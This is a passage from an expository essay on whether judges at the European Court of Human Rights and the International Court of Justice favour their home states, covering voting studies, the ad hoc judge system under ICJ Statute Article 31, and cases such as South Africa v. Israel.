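Researchers have many votes to study. Voeten (2007), in *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, reports that the Court issued 72 judgments in 1996, 889 in 2001 and 1,560 in 2006, by which time the total had passed 7,000. The rise followed Protocol 11, a 1998 amendment that made the Court a full-time body and required every member state to let private persons complain to it directly. Judges who disagree with a judgment can publish their reasons, so the record includes arguments as well as votes. Because national judges also hear many cases against other governments, researchers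 can distinguish a judge who defers to governments in general from one who favours the home state.

When the national judge is ill, has a conflict of interest or has left office, an ad hoc judge sits instead. Drzemczewski (2025), in *Revisiting the Issue of Designation of ad hoc Judges*, cites an official count of 143 such cases between January 2017 and September 2023. In 108 of them, the replacement came from a list supplied by the government. In the other 35, it was one of the Court's elected judges, who would normally hold another country's seat.

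One of these replacements caused a row in Poland. In 2023 the Court heard a complaint by Lech Wałęsa, the former Polish president, about the independence of the Polish courts. Poland's elected judge withdrew. His intended replacement disclosed that he knew the president of the Polish court chamber whose independence was at issue, because they worked in the same law faculty. The Strasbourg judges decided that he should not sit. They also found that fewer than three people on Poland's list met the requirements, so the president of their chamber appointed the Greek judge. The judgment against Poland was unanimous. Zbigniew Ziobro, then Poland's justice minister, accused the Court of breaking the law by sitting without a Polish judge, though the Court's rules expressly provide for this situation.

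### Activist and restrained judges

In his 2007 article, Voeten used every dissent by the Court's judges up to June 2006 to estimate each judge's ideal point, with the methods that political scientists use to place US Supreme Court judges between liberal and conservative. The resulting scale runs from activism to restraint. Voeten defines an activist judge narrowly, as one who is more likely than a restrained judge to rule for the person complaining on the same legal facts. The judges in Strasbourg thus disagree mainly about how much latitude, or "margin of appreciation", to give governments in general.

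Counting how often judges vote for or against their own state can mislead, because the count ignores how the other judges voted. In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom*, decided in October 2005, the Grand Chamber ruled 12–5 against the British law that stopped prisoners from voting. The British judge, Nicolas Bratza, voted with the majority, while the judges from Switzerland, France, Denmark, Russia and Norway dissented. The following month, in *Leyla Şahin v. Turkey*, the Grand Chamber allowed Turkey to ban headscarves in its universities. Turkey's judge voted for Turkey, as did every other judge except Françoise Tulkens of Belgium.

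Governments that wanted to join the European Union, and those that favoured European integration, tended to appoint more activist judges. Voeten argues that candidates for EU membership used their appointments to signal that they took human rights seriously. Differences in legal culture did not explain how activist judges were, and judges from countries with poor human rights records were no less activist than the rest.

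This supports the selection explanation, though not in its simplest form. When Voeten wrote, each government proposed three candidates, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, elected one, usually the government's favourite. Governments could therefore choose judges who shared their outlook, and evidently did, but some chose people who would be strict with every government, including their own. Larsson and colleagues cite research from 2020 which found that some governments critical of the Court had begun to appoint more restrained judges, while others continued to send activists. A restrained judge is useful to a government that expects to be sued, even if the judge treats all governments alike.

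A few replacements were more openly political. Willi Fuhrmann, an Austrian judge and former Social Democratic member of parliament, lost his seat on the Court after his party lost an election at home. In Moldova, a new communist government replaced Tudor Pantiru after promising to "send real patriots" to its missions abroad. Voeten gives both as examples of selection, but they also bear on judges' careers. Other judges would have learned from them that a second term depended on who was in power at home. It is less clear that they would have learned to vote for their home state, since Fuhrmann seems to have lost his seat because of his party, regardless of how he voted.

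### Testing the lean towards the home state

Voeten examined bias directly in a second article, *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008). It again uses dissents, this time to identify which judges are more likely than their colleagues in the same case to vote that a government violated the Convention. Its variables correspond fairly closely to the rival explanations.

Several of Voeten's variables concern careers. Judges then had to retire at 70, so a judge close to that age could not expect another term and had little reason to fear angering the government. The home country's income matters because a judge from a poorer state may find it harder to match a Strasbourg salary after leaving. A former diplomat has spent years defending the state's position and may hope to return to its service. Voeten also included each judge's general restraint towards governments, which reflects policy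 views, to distinguish judges who trust all governments from those who trust their own. To measure geopolitical ties, Voeten used trade between the judge's home state and the accused state and the similarity of their votes at the United Nations. If judges' rulings reflected their governments' friendships and disputes, judges should be more lenient towards trading partners and states that vote like their own.

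Voeten found that judges favoured their home state, but no evidence that they systematically favoured states geopolitically or culturally close to it. As Larsson and colleagues summarise the result, judges are less likely than others to find a violation by the state that nominated them, but do not otherwise vote according to its interests. This weakens the idea that judges also identify with countries similar to their own, because that sympathy would have shown up in the many cases where the judge's own state was not accused. Attachment to their own country may still influence them.

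The career variables gave some evidence that insecure judges favour their governments more, though Voeten treats this as weaker than the evidence on policy views. Judges differed consistently in how far they deferred to states, whichever state was accused. Work on international courts has also found that former diplomats show more national bias than other judges. Either career incentives or loyalty could explain this. A diplomat may lean towards home in the hope of another posting, or because the government picked someone who had already served it for decades.

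The national bias Voeten found was also larger on politically sensitive issues. Governments watch such cases more closely, so a judge who feared for a job would be most careful there. But a judge is also likely to care most about the country in these cases, and a government that selected for loyalty would expect to benefit from it in them. The result therefore fits all three explanations. It does count against the view that national judges depart from their colleagues only because they know the domestic law better, unless that knowledge matters more in sensitive cases.

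Judges from former socialist countries were more willing than others to find violations by their own and other former socialist governments. Theories of loyalty do not predict this. Voeten interprets it as a sign that these judges wanted to correct injustices left over from the old system. His 2007 findings suggest another reason. Many of these countries were trying to join the EU at the time, and their governments had an interest in sending strict judges. The judges' motives and their governments' motives would lead to the same votes, so votes alone cannot separate the two.

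These results cover only votes on judgments, but a national judge could influence a case long before that. In the system Voeten describes, the rapporteur, the judge who first prepared a complaint, was generally the national judge. The rapporteur could send the complaint to a committee of three, which included the rapporteur and could dismiss it if all three agreed. Most complaints ended there, so a study of dissents could not detect any bias in how they were handled. National judges may also persuade colleagues in the private deliberations. If they do, the vote will be unanimous and won't show their influence.

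### When judges could no longer seek a second term

In 2010 an amendment to the Convention replaced the judges' renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms, effective immediately for judges already on the bench. This is the nearest thing to an experiment in this literature, because the same judges, chosen by the same governments, could suddenly no longer seek reappointment, while their nationality, legal training and presumably their opinions stayed the same.

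Stiansen's *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* compares how likely judges were, before and after the reform, to side with the states that nominated them. It finds that judges serving at the time became significantly less likely to do so once they knew that they could not be reappointed. Stiansen had given reasons why the reform might make no difference. Governments can reward a loyal judge with another prestigious office, and judges of high standing with settled legal philosophies may not be influenced by the prospect of a second term. Larsson and colleagues report the same result from the article that followed in 2022.

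This is probably the strongest evidence for the career explanation. If the lean came entirely from governments choosing loyal judges, from judges' attachment to their country or from their better knowledge of its law, judges already in office should have kept voting as before. These other causes may still contribute, since the lean shrank but nobody has shown that it vanished.

Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, looked at what judges wrote as well as how they voted. Since often no outcome would prove a judge's independence, they analysed the arguments in separate opinions, which judges publish alongside a judgment, from before and after the change in terms.

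Judges on non-renewable terms wrote more opinions overall. More of these opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. The larger number of opinions alone can't explain this shift, because defences should then have become more common too. These judges were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem, and to tell their own state how to carry out a judgment and improve its protection of rights. A judge hoping for renomination would have had good reason not to give such advice.

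The study is less able than Stiansen's to rule out selection, to the extent that it compares judges who joined after 2010 with those who left before. The new judges' terms were longer as well as non-renewable. In 2010 the Council of Europe also created an expert panel to check candidates' qualifications, which may have brought in different kinds of judges. But the two studies use different evidence and find a change in the same direction, so the result is less likely to be due to how either one measured bias.

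Judges on the Court can no longer serve a second term, but Larsson and colleagues point out that those who do not retire afterwards will need another job, and that support from the home state is often crucial for posts at home and on other international courts. According to the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which elects the judges, candidates must now be under 65 when the government's shortlist is due. A judge elected near that limit will be in their seventies when the term ends, so being unpopular at home matters less to them than to a judge elected at 45, who will be looking for work at 54. The pressure may also differ between men and women. *Gender and judging revisited* (2024) argues that the bias women face in selection throughout their careers makes them more inclined to support those in charge of their appointment.

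Governments elsewhere still evaluate judges when deciding whether to reappoint them. *Shaping the Bench* (2026) examined reappointments to the Court of Justice of the European Union and found that both a judge's ideology and the judge's impact on the court affected the decision. Unlike Strasbourg, most international courts allow reappointment, and 16 of the 24 that Larsson and colleagues compared do so expressly.

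Ad hoc judges at Strasbourg offer a last test of whether governments select judges for loyalty, because governments choose them with fewer controls than apply to elected judges. Bemelmans-Videc (2012), in *Ad hoc judges at the European Court of Human Rights*, notes that until shortly before that report governments named them after proceedings had begun, when they already knew the complaint. Since 2010 the president of the chamber has chosen from a list drawn up in advance. If governments select for loyalty, ad hoc judges should have favoured their own state most under the old system.

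van der Sloot (2022), in *The ad hoc judge*, analysed all the cases in which an ad hoc judge had sat and found less than the critics expected. These judges did side with their government more often than judges from other countries did. But the difference often concerned only one or two points in a case, and the same judge would vote against the government on others. In very few cases did the ad hoc judge have the deciding vote.

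A court can have clearly biased national judges and still produce judgments that are nearly always what an unbiased bench would have decided. In a chamber of seven, the national judge decides the outcome only if the other six divide three to three. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens in 5% of cases and that bias makes the national judge 40 percentage points more likely to support the government, roughly the gap between party and non-party judges at the ICJ. Bias would then change the result in 2% of cases (0.05 × 0.40).

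### Why geopolitics shows up in The Hague and not in Strasbourg

Studies of the ICJ do find that judges' votes follow their home states' wealth or international alignments, though they disagree about which of these matters. The difference between the two courts may lie in who is complaining. Most Strasbourg complaints are brought by a person against a government, often that person's own. An Italian who complains about slow courts is neither an ally nor a rival of the judge's home state, and a ruling against Italy does little for Italy's competitors. In a dispute between two states, any ruling for one goes against the other, and third countries usually have a preference.

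If this is right, geopolitical bias should reappear wherever states sue each other. The World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body decided trade disputes between governments, provides some support. Larsson and colleagues cite a study by Eric Arias which found that the Body's members favoured their home states. Cases were allocated at random, so it is reasonable to treat nationality as the cause. But cases involving the United States drove most of the result, and favouring one's own state is different from favouring its allies. States sometimes sue each other in Strasbourg, but too rarely for statistical analysis. In *Georgia v. Russia (I)*, in 2014, the Grand Chamber held by 16 votes to 1 that Russia had unlawfully expelled Georgians en masse. The Russian judge was the only dissenter. This vote is consistent with home bias without bloc voting, but a single lopsided case is weak evidence.

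The stakes are also usually lower in Strasbourg. The Court can order a state to pay compensation and ask it to change its law, but the Council of Europe has few ways to enforce this beyond embarrassing the state. The ICJ, by contrast, decides where borders run and whether a state has committed genocide. Voeten's finding that national bias grew on sensitive issues fits the idea that judges favour their own state more when more is at stake. Strasbourg's members have also all accepted the same set of rights, which may matter, although in the years Voeten studied they included Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan as well as the Nordic countries.

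Judges at the two courts have also depended on different people for reappointment. When Strasbourg terms were renewable, judges who wanted another one mainly needed their home government to renominate them. An ICJ judge has to win a UN election, and Larsson and colleagues expect judges who depend on majority votes to seek support from a wider coalition of states. Career worries alone might therefore produce a narrow home bias in Strasbourg and something closer to bloc voting in The Hague, even if judges at both courts identified equally strongly with their countries.

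If a study of thousands of Strasbourg judgments finds no geopolitical pattern, any effect is probably small, because a large one would likely show up in that much data. The ICJ studies rest on far fewer cases, and an effect found in a small sample can be partly due to chance, which may be why their results conflict.

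## The judge ad hoc: giving each side a judge

A court needs a rule for cases that involve a judge's home state. The European Court of Human Rights seats the national judge and relies on the other judges, six in a Chamber or sixteen in the Grand Chamber, to outvote a biased one. The ICJ also seats the national judge, but Article 31 of its Statute lets the opposing state add a judge of its own choosing.

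### How Article 31 works

Under Article 31 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, an elected judge whose home state is a party to a case keeps the right to sit. If only one party has a national on the bench, the other may choose a judge for the case. If neither has one, each may choose. The bench therefore has up to fifteen members when both parties have a national among the elected judges, sixteen when one does and seventeen when neither does.

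States do not have to use their right to choose a judge ad hoc. Kirchmair lists several disputes in which neither side chose one, including Cambodia's case against Thailand over the temple of Preah Vihear, which the Court decided in 1962. Under the Rules of Court, a state can also offer to abstain from choosing one if its opponent does the same.

A judge ad hoc need not be a national of the state that chooses them. The state should preferably choose someone who has been a candidate for an elected seat, but it may choose someone else. The other side can object, and the Court then decides.

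A judge ad hoc votes on equal terms with the elected judges and must have the same qualifications, make the same declaration of impartiality and follow the same rules on standing aside. Elected judges may not have another occupation or act as counsel in any case, but the Court pays judges ad hoc by the day and its Statute leaves them free to practise law. A lawyer could therefore sit as a judge in one case and then argue another before the same colleagues. To discourage this, the Court issued a practice direction in 2002 asking states not to choose a judge ad hoc who is acting as agent, counsel or advocate in another ICJ case or has done so in the previous three years. It also asked them not to hire a sitting judge ad hoc as counsel in another case.

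The equality is also limited in practice. Judges ad hoc can argue in the deliberations and vote, but according to a commentary on the Statute that Kirchmair cites, they rarely, if ever, sit on the committees that draft judgments.

In a small chamber of the Court, the parties' judges replace members instead of joining them. The president asks one or two judges in the chamber to give up their places to elected judges who are nationals of the parties. If there are none, the parties choose judges to fill the places.

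### Parties in the same interest

When several states on the same side of a case are "in the same interest", paragraph 5 of Article 31 counts them as one party, so they get one judge between them. In *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice*, Brower and Lando (2020) found only two sets of cases in which the ICJ had applied the paragraph to joined proceedings. Ethiopia and Liberia shared a judge against South Africa, and Denmark and the Netherlands shared one against Germany. In 1973 the Court also refused Germany a judge of its own against Iceland, because a British judge was on the bench and Britain had brought a parallel case about the same fishing limits.

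In other cases the Court has been less strict about treating states as parties in the same interest. Libya sued Britain and the United States separately over the Lockerbie bombing, and the Court held that the two were not in the same interest. In the case against Britain, Libya therefore faced a judge chosen by Britain as well as the elected American judge. Yugoslavia faced a worse imbalance in its 1999 cases against ten NATO states. Five of them already had nationals on the bench, and the others could add judges ad hoc in their own cases. Milenko Kreća, Yugoslavia's judge ad hoc, wrote that real equality would have let Yugoslavia choose five judges. By 2004 the Court had changed course and kept the respondents' judges ad hoc off the bench for its rulings on jurisdiction. The only reason it gave was that British, Dutch and French judges were already sitting.

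The decision whether to allow a judge ad hoc can settle a case. Before the Permanent Court's 8 to 7 opinion against the Austro-German customs union in 1931, Austria asked for a judge ad hoc, and so did Czechoslovakia, which opposed the union. The Court refused both because judges from states with the same interests were already sitting. Jiménez de Aréchaga (1971), in *Judges ad hoc in Advisory Proceedings*, considers the refusal of an Austrian judge decisive. If the Court had admitted only the Austrian judge, one more vote for the union would have produced a tie, and the Japanese president, Mineichirō Adachi, who was in the minority, would have broken it in Austria's favour. If the Court had granted both requests, a Czechoslovak vote against the union would probably have made the result 9 to 8.

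### The argument of 1920

Ten jurists met in The Hague from 16 June to 24 July 1920 to draft the statute of the Permanent Court. Kirchmair traces their dispute over national judges through the minutes, which summarize the discussion rather than record it verbatim. Lord Phillimore, an English judge, wanted each party to have a judge of its nationality, to protect its interests and to help the other judges with questions that required special knowledge of its legal system. Adachi, another member of the committee, thought these judges could explain a judgment to people at home. He had in mind powerful states and the countries of the Far East, whose traditions differed from those of most of the judges.

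Albert de Lapradelle, a French professor, asked whether a judge ad hoc could publish a dissent. When Phillimore confirmed that he could, de Lapradelle predicted that such a judge would always record disapproval of a ruling against his own country. He wanted judges ad hoc used only as a last resort. Bernard Loder, a Dutch judge who later became the Permanent Court's first president, objected on principle. He argued that parties choose their judges in arbitration and that a court of justice should not adopt this practice. He would accept at most an assessor, who advises the bench but has no vote.

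Phillimore did not think assessors were practical. If one party had an elected judge and the other had only an assessor, the two would also be unequal in rank, and several members found it inadmissible to demote the elected judge to assessor. Baron Descamps, the Belgian chairman, suggested replacing the elected judge with an assessor as well. Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, answered that assessors would satisfy neither the great powers nor the small ones.

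De Lapradelle then described what he saw as the stages of international justice. At the highest stage, nobody would need to interfere with the bench, because judges would be "not denationalised but super-nationalised". The world had not reached that stage in 1920, so he proposed that a judge withdraw from a case involving his own country and an assessor take his place. The committee settled the matter at a closed meeting, of which no record survives. Its plan gave each party a judge with a vote.

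According to Jiménez de Aréchaga, an ICJ judge when he wrote, the great powers insisted on always having a national on the bench, and none of them offered to have that judge stand aside when it was a party. The smaller states therefore had no reason to give up judges ad hoc. Sweden objected that a court would gain nothing from having national interests represented in its deliberations, but the League of Nations Assembly approved the arrangement unanimously.

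In its report, the committee said there was "no danger" that judges would be partial to their own states. The judges soon took a different view. In 1925 the Permanent Court gave an advisory opinion on a dispute between Britain and Turkey over Mosul with a British judge on the bench and no Turkish one. A proposal to allow judges ad hoc in advisory proceedings failed the next year, partly because Loder argued that Article 31 was an exception to the Court's normal composition and should be read strictly. In 1927 a committee of three judges, including Loder, reported in favour of the change, and the Court adopted it by nine votes to two.

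Their report said that of all influences, "none is more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle" than allegiance to one's country. It also noted that the drafters of the Statute could have secured equality in 1920 by disqualifying judges on grounds of allegiance, but chose instead to put both parties on the same footing.

### A vote and a voice

Equality explains why a state may choose a judge when its opponent already has one, but not why both may choose when neither has one, since they are already equal. That part of Article 31 makes sense only if having a judge is valuable in itself. In *Speech of Judge Joan E. Donoghue* (2022), Donoghue, an American who was then the ICJ's president, argues that the drafters mainly wanted to build confidence in the Court. Root thought that states would be reassured if at least one person on the bench could understand them.

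Elihu Lauterpacht gave the best-known account of what the role requires in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht* (1993), after Bosnia and Herzegovina chose him for its genocide case against Yugoslavia. He rejected the common assumption that a judge ad hoc represents the appointing state and is committed in advance to its position. The declaration of impartiality binds such a judge as fully as any other. But he wrote that a judge ad hoc has a special obligation to try to ensure that the other judges fully appreciate every relevant argument in favour of the appointing party, and that any separate or dissenting opinion the judge ad hoc writes reflects those arguments, even if it doesn't accept them.

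In Donoghue's example, the judges are coming to think that exhibit 123 proves State A's point, and a judge ad hoc may be able to remind them of exhibit 456, which points the other way. She says any balancing happens more in these private exchanges than in the vote. A judge who constantly argues for the appointing state will lose credibility with the others, and Donoghue quotes her predecessor Rosalyn Higgins as saying that the best judges ad hoc are not extra advocates for the team.

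At least five later judges ad hoc endorsed Lauterpacht's description in their own opinions. He was less confident about how the role worked in practice. In a discussion published in 1997, he described an unspoken premise that anyone a state appoints will inevitably favour it, or be under strong emotional pressure to do so, and said he feared the premise was correct.

Donoghue thinks that states have come to share Lauterpacht's view of the role. In cases that began between 1946 and 1955, over 80% of judges ad hoc were nationals of the state that chose them, compared with 18% in cases that began between 2012 and 2021. She infers that states now look for people who know the Court or the subject of the dispute, and whom the other judges will find credible. Brower and Lando note that states more often choose former elected judges, and that some judges ad hoc go on to win elected seats, five of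 them within three years of the end of the case. They conclude that judges ad hoc now improve the Court's reputation for impartiality. Brower was serving as a judge ad hoc at the time and Lando worked for the Court, so they knew the institution well and had some reason to think well of it.

The voting figures do not show the same change. In Suh's older data, when most judges ad hoc were nationals of the state that appointed them, they backed that state about nine times in ten. They did so about as often in Ma and Guo's cases from 2005 to 2016. If nationality were the main cause of this tendency, it should have shrunk as states appointed more foreigners. A state can evidently find a distinguished foreigner who already agrees with it, or who comes to agree after being chosen. Donoghue may still be right about what happens in the deliberations, which nobody outside can check.

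Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge who raised the question of appearances in the Israeli wall case, drew a different conclusion from the same trend. He argued that states that pick foreigners cannot mainly want someone to explain their domestic law, and that ICJ cases seldom depend on domestic law. He also thought that judges did not need help to follow a party's arguments, because explaining them is the job of the party's lawyers. Hersch Lauterpacht had made the same point decades earlier. The Court has many opportunities to ask for information during the proceedings.

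### What the balancing can correct

The effect on results is easier to calculate. Suppose that judges vote independently and that a judge with no tie to either party has a 50% chance of voting for each. One of the fifteen elected judges is a national of State A and has a 90% chance of voting for it. None of them is a national of State B.

A needs eight votes out of fifteen. If its national votes for it, A needs at least seven votes from the other fourteen judges, and the chance of that is 60.5%. If its national votes against it, A needs at least eight, and the chance is 39.5%. A's overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 60.5% + 0.1 × 39.5%, or about 58%.

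Now B chooses a judge ad hoc who is just as partisan. Each state then wins half the time if ties are split evenly between them. That condition matters because, with sixteen judges, about a fifth of these cases end 8 to 8 and the president decides them with a casting vote. Under the Rules of Court, a president who is a national of one of the parties does not preside over the case, but the casting vote can still go to a national of a party's ally.

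The result is different if each of the other fourteen judges votes for A with a probability of 55%, perhaps because most come from states friendly to A. Each party still has a judge who supports it 90% of the time.

| Fourteen other judges | Party judges | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Each 50% for A | A only | 58% |
| Each 50% for A | A and B | 50% |
| Each 55% for A | A and B | 64% |
| Each 55% for A | B only | 57% |
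| Each 55% for A | Neither | 64% |

The judge ad hoc has no effect on this advantage, because the two party judges offset each other. Even if B had a party judge and A had none, A would win 57% of the time. Fourteen judges who each vote for A 55% of the time give A an average of 7.7 votes to B's 6.3, a margin of 1.4. A party judge who votes for their own side 90% of the time adds an average margin of 0.8, so B would need almost two extra party judges to catch up. A five-point lean is also much harder to detect in a single judge than a party judge's forty-point lean.

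The model exaggerates how close cases are, because judges who read the same pleadings and apply the same law do not vote independently. In the 50% model, the winning side gets less than 70% of the fourteen non-party votes about 82% of the time. In Chang's count of real claims, which also leaves out party judges, the figure was only 11%. If roughly one claim in eight were a toss-up and party judges made no difference to the rest, an unopposed national would add about one percentage point to a state's chances over all claims, and the 55% lean would add just under two. The effect is concentrated in the few closely divided cases. These figures are very rough, but they support Donoghue's remark that one guaranteed vote out of sixteen or seventeen is worth little to a state.

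### Israel's two judges

When South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel, neither state had a national among the elected judges. Each therefore chose a judge ad hoc, bringing the bench to seventeen. South Africa named Dikgang Moseneke, its former deputy chief justice. Israel named Aharon Barak, a former president of its Supreme Court and a public critic of the government's plans to reduce that court's powers.

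On 26 January 2024 the Court ordered six provisional measures, binding instructions that apply until the final judgment. Middle East Eye's *Ron Shapira* describes Barak and Julia Sebutinde, the elected judge from Uganda, as the only two dissenters. Sebutinde opposed all six measures, while Barak opposed four and supported the two that required Israel to prevent and punish incitement to genocide and to allow humanitarian aid into Gaza. Those two measures passed by 16 votes to 1.

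A tally by case would count Barak as voting for the state that appointed him, and on the main question he did. His votes for two of the measures are closer to what Lauterpacht had in mind. They also helped the Court somewhat, because the Israeli government could not dismiss those measures as the work of hostile foreigners when the judge it had chosen supported them. Sebutinde, who had no formal tie to Israel, took its side more consistently than Barak did.

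In May 2024 the Court ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah. Barak and Sebutinde voted against the order. JURIST's *Israel judge on ICJ genocide panel resigns citing personal reasons* (2024) reports that Barak also maintained that it did not require a halt, an interpretation useful to a government that intended to continue.

He resigned the following month for personal and family reasons, in a letter addressed to Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. Under Article 13 of the Statute, an elected judge sends a resignation to the president of the Court. The difference suggests that people see a judge ad hoc as serving the state that made the appointment, even though the solemn declaration requires impartiality.

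Israel replaced Barak with Ron Shapira. Middle East Eye, which is critical of Israel, calls Shapira combative, comparatively inexperienced and a supporter of Netanyahu's judicial reforms. An appointee's politics at home do not determine his votes in The Hague, but the change illustrates a weakness in the arrangement. A government that finds its first choice too independent can choose someone more loyal when the seat becomes vacant, as long as the replacement is formally qualified.

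It may have several chances to do so, since these cases last for years. South Africa must file its next written pleading by November 2027 and Israel must answer by May 2029, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026). The judgment on whether Israel committed genocide will come after that. The elected judges also change during a case. Four of the fifteen left the Court eleven days after the first order, as Moment's *Will Turnover at the ICJ Impact the Genocide Trial?* (2024) notes, but the UN elects their successors, so neither party can choose them alone.

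### Russia's judge in the Ukraine case

Russia gained the right to choose a judge ad hoc partway through the genocide case that Ukraine brought against it in 2022. At first, Russia had an elected judge on the Court, Kirill Gevorgian, so only Ukraine chose a judge ad hoc, Yves Daudet. Gevorgian's term ended on 5 February 2024, leaving no Russian on the bench. Russia then chose Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, whom it had also chosen for another case brought by Ukraine.

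On 5 December 2025 the Court found Russia's counter-claims admissible by eleven votes to four and made them part of the case. The counter-claims accuse Ukraine itself of violating the Genocide Convention. Thirteen elected judges and the two judges ad hoc took part. Even if both judges ad hoc voted with the majority, the elected judges were nine to four in favour, so the result did not depend on their votes.

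The dispute about Tuzmukhamedov concerns his oath. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia’s Judge Ad Hoc* points out that he voted on the counter-claims without making the solemn declaration in open court that judges must make before they take up their duties. The Court had decided the question on written arguments, so there was no hearing at which to make it. The post argues that the Court should have held a short special sitting, as it has for other judges, and that its decision to let him vote had no basis in the Statute or the Rules.

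Readers of the post replied with precedents from 2010, 2013 and 2022, in cases that had nothing to do with Russia, where judges ad hoc had taken part in orders before making their declarations. One reader also argued that the Court could not fairly have left Tuzmukhamedov out, because Daudet had already made his declaration and Ukraine would then have had a judge in the deliberations while Russia had none. That argument is sound as far as equality goes, but a special sitting would have satisfied the Statute as well. The Court instead put the balance of nationalities first and postponed the formal promise of impartiality.

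### Barring party nationals from the bench

Critics of Article 31 think a court should not treat partiality as normal. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a Guyanese judge at the ICJ, wrote in 1990 that he found it hard to reconcile any idea of judicial independence with letting the parties, in effect, pick judges for their own case. Kirchmair goes further and suggests that a judge ad hoc may encourage the elected judge from the opposing state to favour that state too. This is plausible, since each judge may feel a need to cancel the other's vote, but he offers no data.

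Buergenthal proposed in 2006 that elected judges should not take part in cases involving their own country, which would remove the need for judges ad hoc. Kirchmair describes how the ICJ could adopt this practice without amending its Statute. Article 24 allows judges who think they should not sit "for some special reason" to tell the president and withdraw. If one judge withdrew from a case involving their home state and others followed, a convention might develop. The president could eventually ask a reluctant judge to step aside, and the Court would decide if the two disagreed. There is a precedent at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, where judges withdrew from such cases voluntarily for years before the court made it a rule.

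The difficulty is that the home state may be able to fill the empty seat, since the Rules of Court let a state whose national cannot sit choose a judge ad hoc. Kirchmair argues that a judge who withdraws because of nationality is not "unable" to sit, so the rule would not apply. He also has to read paragraph 3 of Article 31, which lets both parties choose when neither has a national on the bench, as covering only states that never had one among the elected judges. Neither reading is the obvious one, and practice goes against them. Brower and Lando list five cases since 2005 in which an elected judge stood aside from a case involving the home state, though Kirchmair assumes that nationality alone was never the reason. Each time, the state chose a replacement. If only one judge withdrew as Kirchmair proposes, the home government would probably just choose another partisan for that very case.

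A rule that removed all party judges would avoid this, but it would probably require an amendment. It would restore equality as well as Article 31 does. In the calculation, fourteen even-handed judges give each side a 50% chance, with or without two partisans who offset each other. The rule would also keep judges who nearly always support their own side off the bench. It would do nothing about blocs, because it would remove only the parties' own judges.

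In 2016 the Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament, finding no legal dispute between the two states. The judges split 8 to 8, and the Court's French president cast the deciding vote. According to a study that Kirchmair cites, six of the eight judges who voted to dismiss came from states with nuclear weapons. The judge ad hoc for the Marshall Islands, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, voted for the islands, and the British judge voted for Britain. Without these two, the vote would have been 7 to 7, and the same president would have broken the tie. The other five judges from nuclear states may have voted entirely on the law, and two judges from states without nuclear weapons agreed with them. But if a party suspected the five of bias, neither adding a judge ad hoc nor removing the national judge would have helped.

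Donoghue defends judges ad hoc by arguing that barring nationals is a convincing alternative only if the aim is to neutralise a vote. If the aim is to assure states that one of the judges will make sure the others hear their arguments, barring nationals would remove that assurance. She considers the assurance important because states are free to stay away from the Court, and many do. States presumably know best what reassures them, and they have kept the judge ad hoc for a century under two statutes.

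But a judge does not need a vote to draw attention to exhibit 456. Loder's assessor could do it, and Article 30 of the Statute still allows the Court to provide for assessors without a vote. The ICJ could use them to keep the voice that Lauterpacht described without the partisan vote. The best objection is still Root's, that this would not satisfy states. Judges ad hoc seem to have a vote largely because governments want them to, even though it rarely changes a result.

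The other defence is that a government that loses unanimously, with even the judge it chose voting against it, will find it hard to tell its public that the bench was prejudiced. France was in that position in 2008, when its judge ad hoc joined the others in finding that it had broken its treaty with Djibouti, and so was Serbia and Montenegro in 2004. This is a modern version of Adachi's hope that judges would explain rulings to their compatriots, and it works only because judges ad hoc rarely vote against the state that chose them. As de Lapradelle foresaw, a judge ad hoc who dissents gives the losing government a respectable legal opinion to quote against the judgment. Dissent is the more common outcome when the bench divides, and none of these writers offers evidence that states comply more readily with a judgment because their own judge took part.

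## Sharing seats among regions and legal systems

A judge ad hoc can offset the judge from the other side, but not the thirteen or more judges who have no tie to either party and normally decide the case. The Statute's only means of balancing those judges is Article 9, which calls for a bench that represents the world's main forms of civilization and principal legal systems. If judges favour states like their own, as the voting studies suggest, judges drawn from many kinds of state will at least have different biases.

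### Two undefined terms

The drafters of 1945 took Article 9 almost unchanged from the Statute of the Permanent Court, as Oyarzabal (2024) notes in *Election of Judges to the International Court of Justice*. The 1920 committee that wrote the article's reference to the main forms of civilization had seven European members, one Japanese, one Brazilian and one American, according to the membership list in *Permanent Court of International Justice*. It had nobody from Africa, China, India or the Arab world. Of the 31 judges of the court it planned, 17 were European.

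Neither Statute defines a form of civilization or a principal legal system, and states have never agreed on a list. Any list would leave somebody out, and governments would have to vote on which civilizations were the main ones. Seats could not be shared out by other divisions, such as those between secular and religious legal traditions or between lawyers who base law on state consent and those who base it on natural law, because these divisions exist within countries.

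Article 9 is also probably not legally binding. Bardo Fassbender, in a commentary that Oyarzabal cites, reads it as an appeal to states to protect the Court's legitimacy, not as an obligation. Enforcing it would be hard because states vote for individual candidates by secret ballot, while Article 9 describes the bench as a whole. A government that voted for five lawyers from the same tradition would not clearly break any rule.

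### From nomination to election

"National groups" of up to four lawyers, rather than governments, formally nominate candidates. Each government names its group's members to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an older institution in The Hague that keeps a list of arbitrators. The drafters hoped that these groups would limit political influence, and Article 6 recommends that they consult their country's highest court and its law faculties, though few seem to do so. In practice, the UN Secretariat sends its invitation to foreign ministries, and the nominations come back through the countries' missions in New York. A government can therefore withhold a nomination it dislikes, and can also remove members of the group.

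The General Assembly and the Security Council then vote on the same day. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which is 97 votes in the Assembly and eight in the Council, where the veto does not apply. Each body must also arrive at exactly five names, as the Center on International Cooperation explains. If fewer than five candidates reach a majority, the body keeps voting, and if more than five do, it votes again on all of them. In 2023 the Assembly finished in one round, but the Council needed five because more than five candidates won a majority in each of the first four, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Five Judges to International Court of Justice*. Candidates on both lists win seats. If any seats remain, both bodies vote again to fill them.

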